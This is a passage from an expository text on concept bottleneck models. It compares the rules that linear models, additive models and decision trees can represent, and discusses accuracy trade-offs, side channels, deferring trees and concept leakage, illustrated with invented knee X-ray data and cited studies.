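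Some rules meet the condition but still aren't linear. Suppose the label requires either narrowing and a spur, or calcification and sclerosis. A patient with only narrowing and a spur must score above the cutoff, and so must a patient with only calcification and sclerosis. A patient with only narrowing and calcification must score at or below it, and so must a patient with only a spur and sclerosis. But the first two patients together have each of the four findings once, and so do the last two, so the two pairs have equal total scores, which is again a contradiction.

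### How many rules are linear

The counts of linear threshold rules below come from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Concepts | Possible rules | Linear threshold rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

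With two binary concepts, a linear model can represent every rule except XOR and its opposite, "both or neither". With five, it can represent almost none of the roughly four billion possible rules. This matters less in practice, because most of those rules are arbitrary tables that nobody would use to define a label, and the model only needs to be right for concept combinations that occur in the data.

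### One expansion for all the models

Any function F of yes-or-no concepts can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products:

F(c) = Σ_S a_S · Π_{j∈S} cⱼ

Here S runs over every subset of the concepts, including the empty one, and a_S is a number. This is the multilinear expansion, and its degree is the number of concepts in its largest product. With z for calcification, some examples are:

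- AND of two findings: ns
- OR of two findings: n + s − ns
- XOR: n + s − 2ns
- parity of three: n + s + z − 2ns − 2nz − 2sz + 4nsz

The logit of a logistic regression or a plain additive model has degree one, because each term contains a single concept. Adding pairwise terms raises the degree to two.

A tree of depth d has a degree of at most d. Each leaf contributes its value multiplied by one factor per test on its path, which is cⱼ if the path requires the concept and 1 − cⱼ if it requires its absence. For the invented tree from the previous section, the estimated risk is

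0.08(1 − n) + 0.95ns + 0.40n(1 − s) = 0.08 + 0.32n + 0.55ns

There is no term for the spur alone, because this tree tests for a spur only when there is narrowing.

The tree's degree applies to the label or risk it outputs directly, while the additive models' degrees apply to a logit, which is then compared with a cutoff to give the label. A logit of degree one can therefore reproduce OR, although OR itself has degree two.

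Matching a tree's labels is also easier than matching its predicted risks. The invented tree predicts "severe" exactly when narrowing and a spur are both present, and logistic regression can represent that rule because it is linear. But in the tree, a spur raises the logit of the predicted risk by 3.35 if there is narrowing and by 0 if there isn't, and logistic regression can't reproduce that difference.

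With pairwise terms, a model can represent the XOR of two binary concepts n and s, for example with the logit n + s − 2ns − 0.5. It can also represent the rule "exactly m of k findings are present". If t is the number of findings present, the logit ½ − (t − m)² is positive only when t equals m, and expanding t² gives only single-concept and pairwise terms.

Parity of three findings remains out of reach. In the table of eight rows, four have an odd number of findings and four have an even number. Suppose we add up a degree-two logit over each set of four rows:

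- The intercept appears four times in each total.
- The term for each single finding appears twice in each.
- The term for each pair appears once in each.

The logits in the odd rows therefore have the same total as those in the even rows. Parity needs a positive logit in every odd row and no positive logit in any even row, which would make the odd total larger. Only the product of all three findings, which is 1 in the last row and 0 elsewhere, can make the totals differ. By the same argument, parity of k concepts needs a term containing all k.

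### A tree can be far larger than a sum

A tree of depth k can represent every rule on k yes-or-no concepts, because it can give each combination of concept values its own leaf. But a linear model can represent some rules that a tree of equal size cannot.

A linear model can represent the majority rule "at least 6 of 11 findings are present" with 12 numbers: eleven weights of 1 and an intercept of −5.5. In a decision tree, a path can stop only after six findings are known to be present or six absent, because before then the label still depends on the remaining findings.

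Some paths end when a sixth finding is present, after j absent ones. The last test on such a path is positive, and the 5 + j tests before it include five positive results in any order, so there are C(5 + j, 5) of these paths, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For j from 0 to 5, the counts are 1, 6, 21, 56, 126 and 252, which add up to 462, or C(11, 5). Another 462 paths end with a sixth absent finding, so the tree has 2 × 462 = 924 leaves. The order of the tests does not change this count, so no tree for this rule has fewer leaves.

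A short tree can only approximate the rule. If all combinations of findings are equally common, the best depth-five tree gives the right label 75% of the time. It would do better on real findings if they tended to occur together, because testing a few would then give more information about the rest.

| Rule | Linear or additive | With pairwise terms | Leaves in the smallest tree |
|---|---|---|---|
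| At least 1 of 11 | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| At least 6 of 11 | Yes | Yes | 924 |
| Exactly 1 of 2 | No | Yes | 4 |
| Both of one pair or both of another | No | Yes | 7 |
| Exactly 2 of 6 | No | Yes | 41 |
| Odd number of 3 | No | No | 8 |

A tree is compact when a few tests determine the label, while a rule that adds small contributions from many findings is more compact as a sum. A sum of small trees can represent both kinds of rule compactly. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sum to imitate an existing label predictor, limiting each tree's depth. In principle, eleven trees with one test each could represent the majority rule, and one tree of depth three could represent the parity of three findings. When there are several trees, the reader has to add up their outputs, so a single path no longer explains the prediction.

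### Why greedy growth misses parity

XOR needs only four leaves, but as the previous section explained, a greedy program can't use information gain to choose the first split when all four combinations of the two findings are equally common. Replacing entropy with another impurity measure doesn't help. *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023) gives two common alternatives for a group in which a proportion p has the label, the Gini index 4p(1−p) and 2√(p(1−p)). Like entropy, both equal 1 for an even mix, so they are still 1 after the split.

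The problem grows with the number of concepts. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, consider XOR of two concepts among n, with every combination equally common. All the impurity measures then rank concepts by their correlation with the label, which is zero for every concept, so all the concepts tie. In the worst case, the program keeps choosing irrelevant concepts, and a greedy tree can need on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than guessing. If the program breaks ties at random among ten concepts, the tree needs about 90 leaves on average, because once a path tests one of the two relevant concepts, the other has the highest possible gain.

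Uneven data make XOR easier to find. If 30% of knees have a spur, whether or not there is narrowing, XOR is true for 70% of knees with narrowing and 30% of those without, so a greedy program gains by testing narrowing first. Real concepts are rarely present in exactly half of all cases, so greedy programs should rarely fail completely on XOR.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues propose also scoring each concept by how well its combinations with a few others correlate with the label. The combination of narrowing and spur correlates perfectly with XOR, so both would get a high score. But the number of combinations to check grows quickly, and the method's guarantee of a reasonably small tree assumes that all concept combinations are equally common.

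*Top-down induction of decision trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2019) studies a different criterion, influence, which is the probability that flipping a concept changes the label. For XOR, the two relevant concepts have an influence of 1 and all others have 0, so a program using this criterion finds the four-leaf tree. Estimating influence requires labels for pairs of cases that differ in a single concept, and patient records may contain few such pairs. Estimation is easier when the tree is meant to imitate an existing label predictor, because you can flip a concept and run that predictor again.

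Blanc, Lange and Tan prove that all the usual greedy programs also build far larger trees than necessary for some rules in which findings can only count towards the label. For linear threshold rules, they cite a proof by Fiat and Pechyony that splitting on influence gives the smallest exact tree. The majority rule is a linear threshold rule, so greedy growth is not the reason its tree has 924 leaves.

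The three MONK problems, the artificial datasets in Schwartz and colleagues' comparison, show the effect on a small scale. On the first, trees from an exact search labelled all 38 test cases correctly, and greedy trees labelled 92.1% correctly, a difference of three cases. On the second, which uses a counting rule, exact search reached 72.5% accuracy when trees could pass up to a quarter of the training cases to a black box, while the two standard greedy versions reached 49.0% and 56.9%. On the third, which has a simple rule and some wrong labels, the methods performed about equally well.

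### What changes with soft concepts

An additive model can't represent XOR even when the concept scores are graded. If narrowing and a spur each have two possible scores, such as 0.1 and 0.9, replacing the weights in the four inequalities with differences between points on the curves leads to the same contradiction. However, an additive model can use a curve to make the label apply only when one score lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A tree can represent this rule with two splits, but logistic regression can't because it has only a single weight for each score.

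An additive model's curves are most useful when the concept is a measured quantity. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) trained a label predictor to find a pendulum's horizontal position from concepts, and it recovered the formula 8 sin(θ) + 10, where θ is the angle. An additive model can represent this formula with one curve. A straight line can't fit this curve, and a tree can only approximate it in steps.

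Trees cannot represent every rule exactly when concepts are soft, because they can no longer give every combination of concept values its own leaf. As *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) describes, the usual programs choose a concept and a threshold for each split, so every boundary runs parallel to an axis. Suppose the label applies when the narrowing and spur scores add up to more than 1. Logistic regression can represent this rule with two equal weights and an intercept, but a tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. If it divides the narrowing scores into 25 equal ranges and splits each range once on the spur score, it has 50 leaves and still misclassifies 1% of cases when the scores are spread evenly.

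The multilinear expansion also works with probabilities. With 0.9 for narrowing and 0.3 for a spur, the invented tree's formula gives 0.08 + 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.517, which matches the soft tree's 52%. This is the average risk over the possible findings if g's probabilities are accurate and the findings are independent.

### Several labels can make a rule linear

Merging or separating labels can change whether a linear model is sufficient. Logistic regression cannot represent "exactly one of two findings" when patients with neither finding and patients with both share a label. But if the labels are "none", "one" and "both", a softmax layer can give them the scores 0, t − 0.5 and 2t − 2, where t is the number of findings. The correct label then has the highest score for t = 0, 1 and 2. A softmax layer also fails if "none" and "both" are merged into one label.

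The CUB bird data are an easy case. After the majority vote, every species has one fixed list of attributes. Let vₘⱼ be 1 if species m has attribute j and 0 if it doesn't, and define the species' score as minus the number of mismatches with the bird:

sₘ = −Σⱼ vₘⱼ + Σⱼ (2vₘⱼ − 1)cⱼ

This is the template method from the first section, written as a linear score. The score is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise, so a linear layer can identify every species whose list is unique.

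Grouping species into families could make the rule nonlinear, because one family may contain species with very different attribute lists. Even so, a linear rule on 112 attributes can represent many groupings. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points in two. For 200 points in 112 dimensions, a flat boundary can make about 97% of all possible divisions. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the points have no special alignment, which is not true of bird attributes.

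### Rule shapes in real concept sets

Shen and colleagues likewise describe the relationship between concepts and labels in CUB as fairly linear. An opaque transformer network was the best label predictor for classifying news articles by topic and predicting the ratings of restaurant reviews, which they attribute to complicated interactions between concepts. This explanation is plausible, since a review's rating could depend on how praise and complaints combine. But rescaled scores or leakage could also explain the transformer's gain, as with the additive models on bird photographs.

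A rule that is correct for true concepts can also fail on predicted ones. De Santis and colleagues tested label predictors built from strict AND rules. These worked well with small concept sets, but their error approached 100% on CUB and CIFAR-10, where there were more than 100 concepts. They attribute this to one wrong concept breaking an AND rule, much as one wrong branch can lead to the wrong leaf in a decision tree. If a rule requires 20 concepts and g predicts each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

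De Santis and colleagues also combined several linear rules with a selector that chooses between them for each image. Two linear rules are enough for XOR: s − 0.5 when there is no narrowing and 0.5 − s when there is. On classification tasks, these mixtures responded better to corrected concepts than the other models with a fixed set of readable rules. De Santis and colleagues think this is probably because the true relationship is close to a mixture of linear functions. The selector is an opaque network that takes the image as input, so a doctor could check both rules and still not know why the model applied one of them to a particular patient.

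## How much accuracy does a readable second stage cost?

A readable label predictor f may be less accurate than an opaque one because it can represent fewer rules. A concept bottleneck model can also lose accuracy because the concepts leave out something that affects the label, or because the concept predictor g gets them wrong. Comparing a readable bottleneck model with an ordinary network measures all these losses together, so it can overstate how much accuracy is lost by making f readable.

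### Three sources of error

Suppose that on the invented data for 200 knees, ignoring calcification, an ordinary network that takes the whole X-ray as input misclassifies 10% of the knees, and a bottleneck model whose f is a tree with a single test, for narrowing, misclassifies 23%. The difference of 13 percentage points has three parts.

| Predictor | Error | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on the X-ray | 10.0% | |
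| Best possible rule on the true findings | 17.0% | 7.0 points |
| Best possible rule on the predicted findings | 19.4% | 2.4 points |
| One-test tree on the predicted findings | 23.0% | 3.6 points |

The first 7 points come from concepts that don't fully determine the label. In these data, 34 of the 200 knees have the less common outcome for their combination of narrowing and spur, so any rule that uses only these two findings misclassifies at least 17% of them. The next 2.4 points come from wrongly predicted concepts, assuming that g always predicts narrowing correctly but gets the spur wrong in one knee out of ten. The last 3.6 points come from the form of f. Logistic regression or a tree with two tests would avoid them, because both can represent the best rule, "narrowing and a spur".

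In general, if E stands for the error rate,

E(model) − E(input) = [E(true concepts) − E(input)] + [E(predicted concepts) − E(true concepts)] + [E(model) − E(predicted concepts)]

The first three E terms are the lowest errors that any rule could reach from the input, the true concepts and the predicted concepts, respectively. The last bracket is the extra error from the chosen f, including failures of training, such as a greedy algorithm missing a good tree. The middle bracket can be negative if f receives soft concepts, because they may leak more information about the label than the true concepts contain.

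A poor concept predictor can also make the accuracy lost to a restrictive f look small. If g detected every spur correctly, the one-test tree would still have an error of 23%, but the best rule's error would be 17%, so the gap between them would grow from 3.6 to 6 points.

The lowest possible errors are unknown for real data, so the practical substitute is to train the concept predictor g, keep it fixed, and fit a readable and an opaque label predictor f to the same concept scores. The difference between their errors on new cases estimates the accuracy lost by using the readable one. Joint training makes this comparison invalid because g adapts to each f, so the two label predictors no longer receive the same scores.

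### Why the bird data hide the price

Majority voting gave each species a single list of attributes, so a linear layer or a large enough tree can tell apart all species with different lists. The form of f therefore has almost no effect on accuracy when the true lists are the input, and nearly all the remaining error comes from g.

In the independent and sequential models of Koh and colleagues, g got 3.4% of the 112 bird concepts wrong on average, or nearly four per photograph. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. The independent model still identified 76% of the birds, so its linear layer must tolerate most of these mistakes. Results on CUB therefore reflect how well f tolerates mistakes more than which rules it can represent.

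A tree uses fewer concepts per bird. If each of eight tests independently went wrong 3.4% of the time, all eight would be right for about 76% of photographs. This estimate is probably too high. Most attributes are absent from most birds and therefore easy to predict, but a tree tends to split on attributes that divide the birds more evenly, and these are likely to be harder to predict.

### What the 2020 errors measured

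Koh and colleagues reported the following errors in 2020. The bird column shows the share of photographs misclassified, and the knee column shows the root mean square error on the 0-to-3 severity scale.

| Model | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
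| Network without the bottleneck layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Network that predicts the concepts as an extra task | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The 6.5-point gap between the independent bottleneck and the standard network must come mainly from what the units in the narrow layer had to represent and how the researchers trained the two stages, rather than from the linear f. The standard network keeps the narrow layer and the label predictor that follows it, and only drops the requirement that the units match concepts. With a linear layer on those units, it reached an error of 17.5%, almost the same as the network without the narrow layer.

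The three bottleneck models use the same form of f on the bird data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of f either. Joint training changed the concept scores, which lowered the species error by more than 4 percentage points relative to sequential training. The scores may have become more accurate measures of the concepts, or they may have leaked information about the species. The average concept error fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.1%, but this doesn't rule out leakage.

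For the knees, f was a small opaque network, so the second column gives no evidence about readable label predictors. It does show that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy. The sequential and joint models had lower errors than the standard network, and when trained on a quarter of the data, the sequential model did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

### Holding the inputs fixed

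Radenovic and colleagues' experiments with additive models come closer to a fair test, because every label predictor received the same detector scores. The linear layer scored modestly below the opaque network, by 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points. Additive models with pairwise terms closed the gap, but they had too many of these terms to read.

Tabular data allows an even cleaner test because the inputs are given, so no concept predictor can get them wrong. Schwartz and colleagues compared trees with random forests, which average many trees and are too large to read. Both received the same yes-or-no inputs on the datasets below. The trees could defer cases to the forest, but the results are for trees that deferred no test cases.

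| Task | Tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Has a player won at noughts and crosses? | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Is a loan applicant a good credit risk? | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| First MONK problem, an artificial rule without errors | 100.0% | 89.5% |

The tree lost 9 points on noughts and crosses, which has eight possible winning lines that each depend on three squares together. It lost only 1 point on the credit data. On the MONK problem, an exact search found a tree that beat the forest, though the test set had only 38 cases. A readable f can be more accurate if its form matches the true rule, because it has less freedom to fit chance patterns.

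Logistic regression can lose far more accuracy on XOR. If all four combinations of the two findings are equally common, the best linear rule gets three of them right, an accuracy of 75%. But logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes, and on these data the cross-entropy is lowest when both weights are zero. The fitted model therefore gives every patient a probability of one half, which is no better than guessing, while a four-leaf tree would make no mistakes.

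A linear f seems to lose at most a few points of accuracy when concepts contribute to the label additively, but it can get up to half of all predictions wrong when the label depends on how concepts combine. Trees seem to handle combinations better but lose accuracy when many concepts each contribute a little.

### Networks that produce rules

Researchers have tried to get both accuracy and readability by training neural networks whose output is a logical rule. The best-known example for concept bottlenecks is the Entropy-Net. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) tested it in four case studies ranging from clinical data to images. They report that it was more accurate than existing readable models, such as decision trees, and as accurate as opaque ones.

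For each label, the Entropy-Net works as follows:

1. Add up the absolute values of the weights leading from each concept into the network.
2. Turn these totals into relevance scores with a softmax function, and rescale them so that the most relevant concept gets 1.
3. Multiply each concept value by its relevance and pass the results through the network to get a prediction.
4. For the explanation, keep only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, and convert their values to 0 or 1. List the combinations for which the network predicts the label, and join them with OR.

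During training, a penalty on the entropy of the relevance scores pushes the network to rely on few concepts, but it need not reduce the other scores to zero. Suppose the totals in the invented model are 3 for narrowing, 2 for the spur and 1 for calcification. With the softmax in its basic form, the relevance scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. The formula can then include only narrowing, while the network still receives 37% of the spur's value and 14% of calcification's. The network can use these remainders to improve its predictions without the formula showing it. This is one way an accurate network can have low-fidelity formulas, like those Ragkousis and Parbhoo found. Part of the loss from making the model readable then appears as lower fidelity instead of lower accuracy.

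The Deep Concept Reasoner, from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), avoids this gap by computing its prediction from the rule itself. It represents each concept by a probability and an embedding, which is a list of numbers. From each embedding, one small network determines whether the concept is relevant to the label, and another determines whether the rule requires the concept to be present or absent. The model joins the relevant conditions with AND and evaluates the rule on the concept probabilities, for example by taking the smallest value. If the rule for the invented knee is "narrowing and calcification", the result is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.6.

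The networks can produce a different rule for each image. To represent XOR, they can produce "narrowing and no spur" for one knee and "spur and no narrowing" for another. Each rule is a plain AND, but the opaque networks choose which rule to use for each image, which a linear model can't do.

The paper reports improvements of up to 25% over earlier interpretable models. Its tests include three small benchmarks, XOR, Trigonometry and Dot, with increasingly complex relationships between concepts and label. But the 25% doesn't isolate the benefit of a more flexible rule, because the embeddings can contain information about the input that the concept probabilities lack, so a tree or logistic regression fitted to the probabilities would have less information to use.

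Rules written separately for each image are also hard to check in advance. Joining all the rules from the training images with OR gives one formula per label, but a new image may produce a rule that isn't in the formula. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) therefore has the model learn a fixed set of rules and select one of them for each image. Users can read the whole set before using the model and automatically check whether it has a desired property.

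The paper also describes its Concept-based Memory Reasoner as a universal binary classifier, meaning that it can represent any yes-or-no classification. It can do this even with rules that explain nothing. Suppose the set contains "severe if there is narrowing" and "severe if there is no narrowing". For any knee, exactly one of them gives "severe", so a selector that predicts the answer from the X-ray can always pick a rule that produces it. The model would be as accurate as the selector and both rules would be easy to read, but the selector would have determined the answer before either rule was applied.

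### Mixtures of linear or symbolic expressions

De Santis and colleagues extended the idea from logical rules to algebraic expressions in 2026. In their mixtures, a fixed number M of expressions, known as experts, all take the same concepts as input. The selector gives each expression a probability based on the image, and the model averages their predictions:

P(y | x) = Σₘ P(m | x) · P(y | c, expression m)

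In the linear version, each expression has its own weights and intercept. With a single expression, the model is an ordinary linear bottleneck model. Adding more expressions makes it more flexible but gives the user more to read.

De Santis and colleagues prove that enough linear expressions can approximate any continuous function of the concepts. If the function is smooth and the expressions divide the space of concept values into equal parts, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(2/k), where M is the number of expressions and k is the number of concepts. Halving the bound takes twice as many expressions with two concepts, 32 times as many with ten, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many with 112. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for large concept sets, unless the true rule is close to linear, which makes the bound small to begin with.

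The symbolic version lets the user choose which mathematical operations may appear. Training has three stages:

1. Train the concept predictor, the selector and M opaque networks together. The selector thereby divides the training data into M groups.
2. For each group, search for a short formula that uses only the permitted operations and fits the data.
3. Replace the opaque networks with the formulas, and adjust the numbers in them by further training.

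For instance, a user who dislikes exponentials can rule them out and repeat the search without retraining the selector. For classification, De Santis and colleagues allowed addition, subtraction and multiplication. Multiplication lets a single formula represent XOR without help from the selector.

Algebraic expressions reportedly outperformed strict logical rules by up to 65% when there were many concepts. A strict AND rule fails easily when concepts are mispredicted, so much of this gain probably comes from the algebraic expressions' tolerance of mistakes in g.

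De Santis and colleagues also found that using several expressions can compensate for incomplete concepts. The expressions take only the concepts as input, so any missing information that the label depends on has to come from the selector, which uses the image. A mixture may therefore reduce the error from missing concepts as well as the error from a restricted f, and we can't tell from its accuracy alone which of the two it reduced.

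### Side channels past the concepts

A side channel is any route by which information from the input reaches the label predictor without passing through the concepts. Examples are the selector of a mixture and the second predictor in the hybrid post-hoc model. Side channels can recover accuracy that no change to f could, because they supply information that the concepts leave out.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of interpretability. A model has functional interpretability if a person can follow how it computes the label from its inputs, which here is the transparency of f. It has representation interpretability if all those inputs are meaningful. A model with a side channel can have the first without the second. For example, a linear layer's only nonzero weight might belong to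 an unnamed side-channel unit that already contains the answer. The layer is perfectly transparent, but a reader learns nothing about how the concepts affect the label.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) measures how much a model depends on its side channel by comparing the model's predictions in two modes. The default mode uses the side channel as usual. The bottleneck mode replaces the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the image, such as its average over the training data. The score is the share of images for which both modes predict the same label. If the two modes agreed on 150 of the 200 invented knees, the score would be 75%.

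The score is easy to understand, but it needs a fairly large test set. For a score of 60% measured on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%. A high score can also mislead when a label is rare, since two modes that nearly always predict "not severe" will nearly always agree.

Training can reduce the dependence by adding a penalty for disagreement between the modes:

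loss = label loss + α × concept loss + β × difference between the two modes' predictions

A larger β makes the model rely more on concepts but usually lowers its accuracy. Debot and Marra tested this with five kinds of side-channel model, including the Deep Concept Reasoner and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner. Without the penalty, the most accurate versions had low scores, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information needed.

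That task was MNIST-Addition, in which the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits from their images. The concepts identify the digit in each image, so they determine the label completely. With the penalty, models with an opaque neural f were highly accurate without using the side channel. Models with a readable f were either very accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Here the restricted form of f clearly caused this trade-off, because the concepts were sufficient and the opaque models could predict them.

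Part of the linear model's failure comes from how it produces its output, however. Debot and Marra gave each possible sum its own yes-or-no output. "The sum is 1" is then an XOR-like rule, because 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 satisfy it but 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 do not. The same problem affects every sum except 0 and 18. A softmax layer over the 19 sums avoids it, as it does when the labels are numbers of findings. If t is the true sum of the two digits, the layer can give each possible sum m the score

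sₘ = mt − m²/2

This is linear in the concepts and highest when m equals t. The experiment therefore shows the accuracy lost by using a linear layer with separate outputs, a loss that a different output function could have removed.

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner also failed at first, although in bottleneck mode it can apply all its rules at once and join them with OR. Ten simple AND rules are enough for each label, because at most ten pairs of digits give the same sum, but the model didn't learn these rules on its own. When Debot and Marra extracted rules from decision trees fitted to the true concepts and inserted them into the model, it reached near-perfect accuracy with almost no dependence on the side channel. A readable f was therefore sufficient for the task, and the accuracy loss came from how the model learned its rules.

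The CelebA celebrity photographs gave a different result, because their annotated attributes don't fully determine the labels. A linear model with a side channel reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for the label "young" belonged to unnamed units. The penalty moved most of the weight to named concepts such as grey hair. Losing 0.2 percentage points seems a small loss in exchange for weights that a person can interpret, though the comparison uses the most accurate version of each model and doesn't require complete independence from the side channel.

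### Trees that defer hard cases

A side channel usually affects every prediction. Schwartz and colleagues' partially interpretable trees instead predict some cases from the concepts alone and pass the rest to a black box that uses the original input. The tree's tests determine which cases it passes on, so a reader can always see why a case went to the black box, even though the black box's prediction has no explanation.

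The simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then decides separately for each leaf. If n is the number of training cases in the leaf and λ is the price of deferring one case, the leaf defers when

black-box errors + λn < tree errors

Suppose the black box is wrong for 10% of the invented knees in every leaf, and λ is 0.1.

| Leaf | Knees | Tree errors | Black-box errors + λn | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
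| No narrowing | 100 | 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Tree answers |
| Narrowing and spur | 40 | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Tree answers |
| Narrowing, no spur | 60 | 24 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Defer |

Deferring the last leaf reduces the total from 34 errors to 16, or from 17% to 8%. The tree still classifies 140 of the 200 knees, a coverage of 70%. The invented patient, with narrowing but probably no spur, is among those who no longer get an explanation. A hospital that valued explanations more could raise λ, and above 0.3 the tree would classify every knee.

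A hospital could also cap the share of cases that are deferred. The program then chooses the set of leaves that avoids the most errors within that cap, which is a version of the knapsack problem. In tests by Schwartz and colleagues, this improved the summary score by less than 0.3 points compared with setting a penalty for each deferred case.

Schwartz and colleagues found that taking the black box into account while growing the tree gave no consistent advantage on real data, and they prove a bound that helps to explain why. For yes-or-no labels, if the ordinary tree is as accurate as any tree of its kind and the black box is equally reliable everywhere, no other way of growing the tree can lower the error by more than 12.5 percentage points at the same coverage. The bound is smaller if the tree makes few errors on its own. On an artificial dataset where the black box was reliable in only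 one half of the cases, the methods that took the black box into account did perform better.

They also tried a deferring tree as the label predictor for CUB. One network predicted the 112 concepts, which they converted to hard values, and a tree of depth eight either named the species or deferred to a second network that identified birds directly from the photograph. They compared this with a bottleneck model that used soft concepts and had a two-layer network with about 60,000 parameters as its label predictor. The tree matched that model's accuracy while classifying 57% of the photographs itself.

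In one pair of examples, the tree identified a green kingfisher but deferred a belted kingfisher to the black box, which identified it correctly. The two birds had the same results on the first four tests but differed on the fifth, which checked whether the back was grey.

The 57% figure doesn't mean that a tree is as accurate as a neural f on the same concepts. The other 43% of predictions came from a 22.2-million-parameter network that bypassed the concepts, and a gain on those photographs may have offset a loss on the ones the tree classified. The tree also used hard concepts, while the comparison model used soft ones.

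The tree uses predicted concepts, so the path it gives as an explanation can describe the bird wrongly even when the species is right. Coverage may also be uneven, because a leaf defers all its cases together. If most belted kingfishers reach the same deferring leaf, users will rarely get an explanation for that species, even if average coverage is high. CUB was the only dataset in the study with predicted concepts, and its majority-voted annotations make the concept-to-label rule unusually easy. Schwartz and colleagues call for tests on more datasets, and a knee dataset with individually recorded findings would be a harder test.

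## Does a readable second stage make the explanation faithful?

Weights, curves and paths reproduce the label predictor f exactly, but the explanation is faithful only if the scores from the concept predictor g measure the concepts they are named after. Suppose a decision tree tests whether the score for "solid breast pattern" is at least 0.7. A birdwatcher can see from the tree that a photograph passed the test, but not whether g based the score on the breast pattern, the bird's head or the species it recognised.

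An explanation can be unfaithful even when the second stage is readable. A concept's score may contain information beyond that concept, which is called leakage, or the concept predictor g may use the wrong part of the image.

### Information in the decimals

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But suppose g gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and gives dogs the reverse. A logistic regression f with a positive weight on fur and an equal negative weight on tail then separates them perfectly. Its weights seem to mean that fur is evidence for "cat", but f is using differences in the second decimal place of g's outputs, which encode the class.

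Ragkousis and Parbhoo define the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c stands for the hard concepts, ĉ for the soft ones and H for entropy. The formula gives how many bits of information about the label the soft scores add once the hard values are known. If c is the true value, a score that is only a noisy measurement of c leaks nothing.

In the invented knee data, 60 knees have narrowing but no spur, and 24 of them are severe. Suppose their narrowing scores divide them as follows:

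| Narrowing score | Knees | Severe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 60 | 24 | 0.971 |
| At least 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 0.971 |
| Below 0.8 | 30 | 6 | 0.722 |

The average entropy after the split is 0.846 bits, so the score leaks 0.125 bits per knee in this group. If the other groups leak nothing, the average over all 200 knees is 0.037 bits. The split would reduce the errors from 34 to 28, or from 17% to 14%, even though no rule based on the true findings could get below 17%.

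The definition counts all extra information, whatever its source. The score might be higher where the joint space is narrower, which a radiologist would consider part of the finding, or where the X-ray machine left a mark on the film. The number of bits could be the same in both cases, so a measure of leakage does not show how misleading the explanation is.

Havasi and colleagues found that one jointly trained model with a linear f predicted the right species for 82.1% of the CUB bird photographs, but predicted all 112 concepts correctly for only 0.1%. This alone doesn't prove leakage, because a linear layer can tolerate a few wrong concepts per photograph. There is stronger evidence in the fact that correcting the concepts by hand quickly made the jointly trained models' predictions worse, so the corrections must have removed something that f was using.

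### Two linear layers make one

Many recent models calculate concept scores as a linear function of a pretrained network's features. Write h for the features, W₁ for the weights of g and W₂ for the weights of f. The label scores are then

s = W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h = Wh

The two layers are equivalent to one linear layer from the unnamed features to the labels. Suppose there are two features, h₁ and h₂, and the right label score is 2h₁. If the concept scores are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, giving each a weight of 1 produces 2h₁. Naming the concepts "striped" and "lives in water" doesn't change this result. With enough concepts, the label predictor can produce any linear combination of the features in this way.

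Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts for classifying ImageNet100, which has 100 categories of photograph. They trained g to match a vision-language model's similarity scores between each image and each string. The linear model f was more than 85% accurate, and it did as well with vocabulary from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. A chart of f's weights would describe the model exactly but wouldn't explain its predictions, because the words don't describe what is in the photographs.

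Because the two linear layers reduce to one, high label accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are real. A linear g can still measure a real concept accurately.

Tapli and colleagues propose splitting g into two layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the layers can no longer merge into one. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from 85.5% to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

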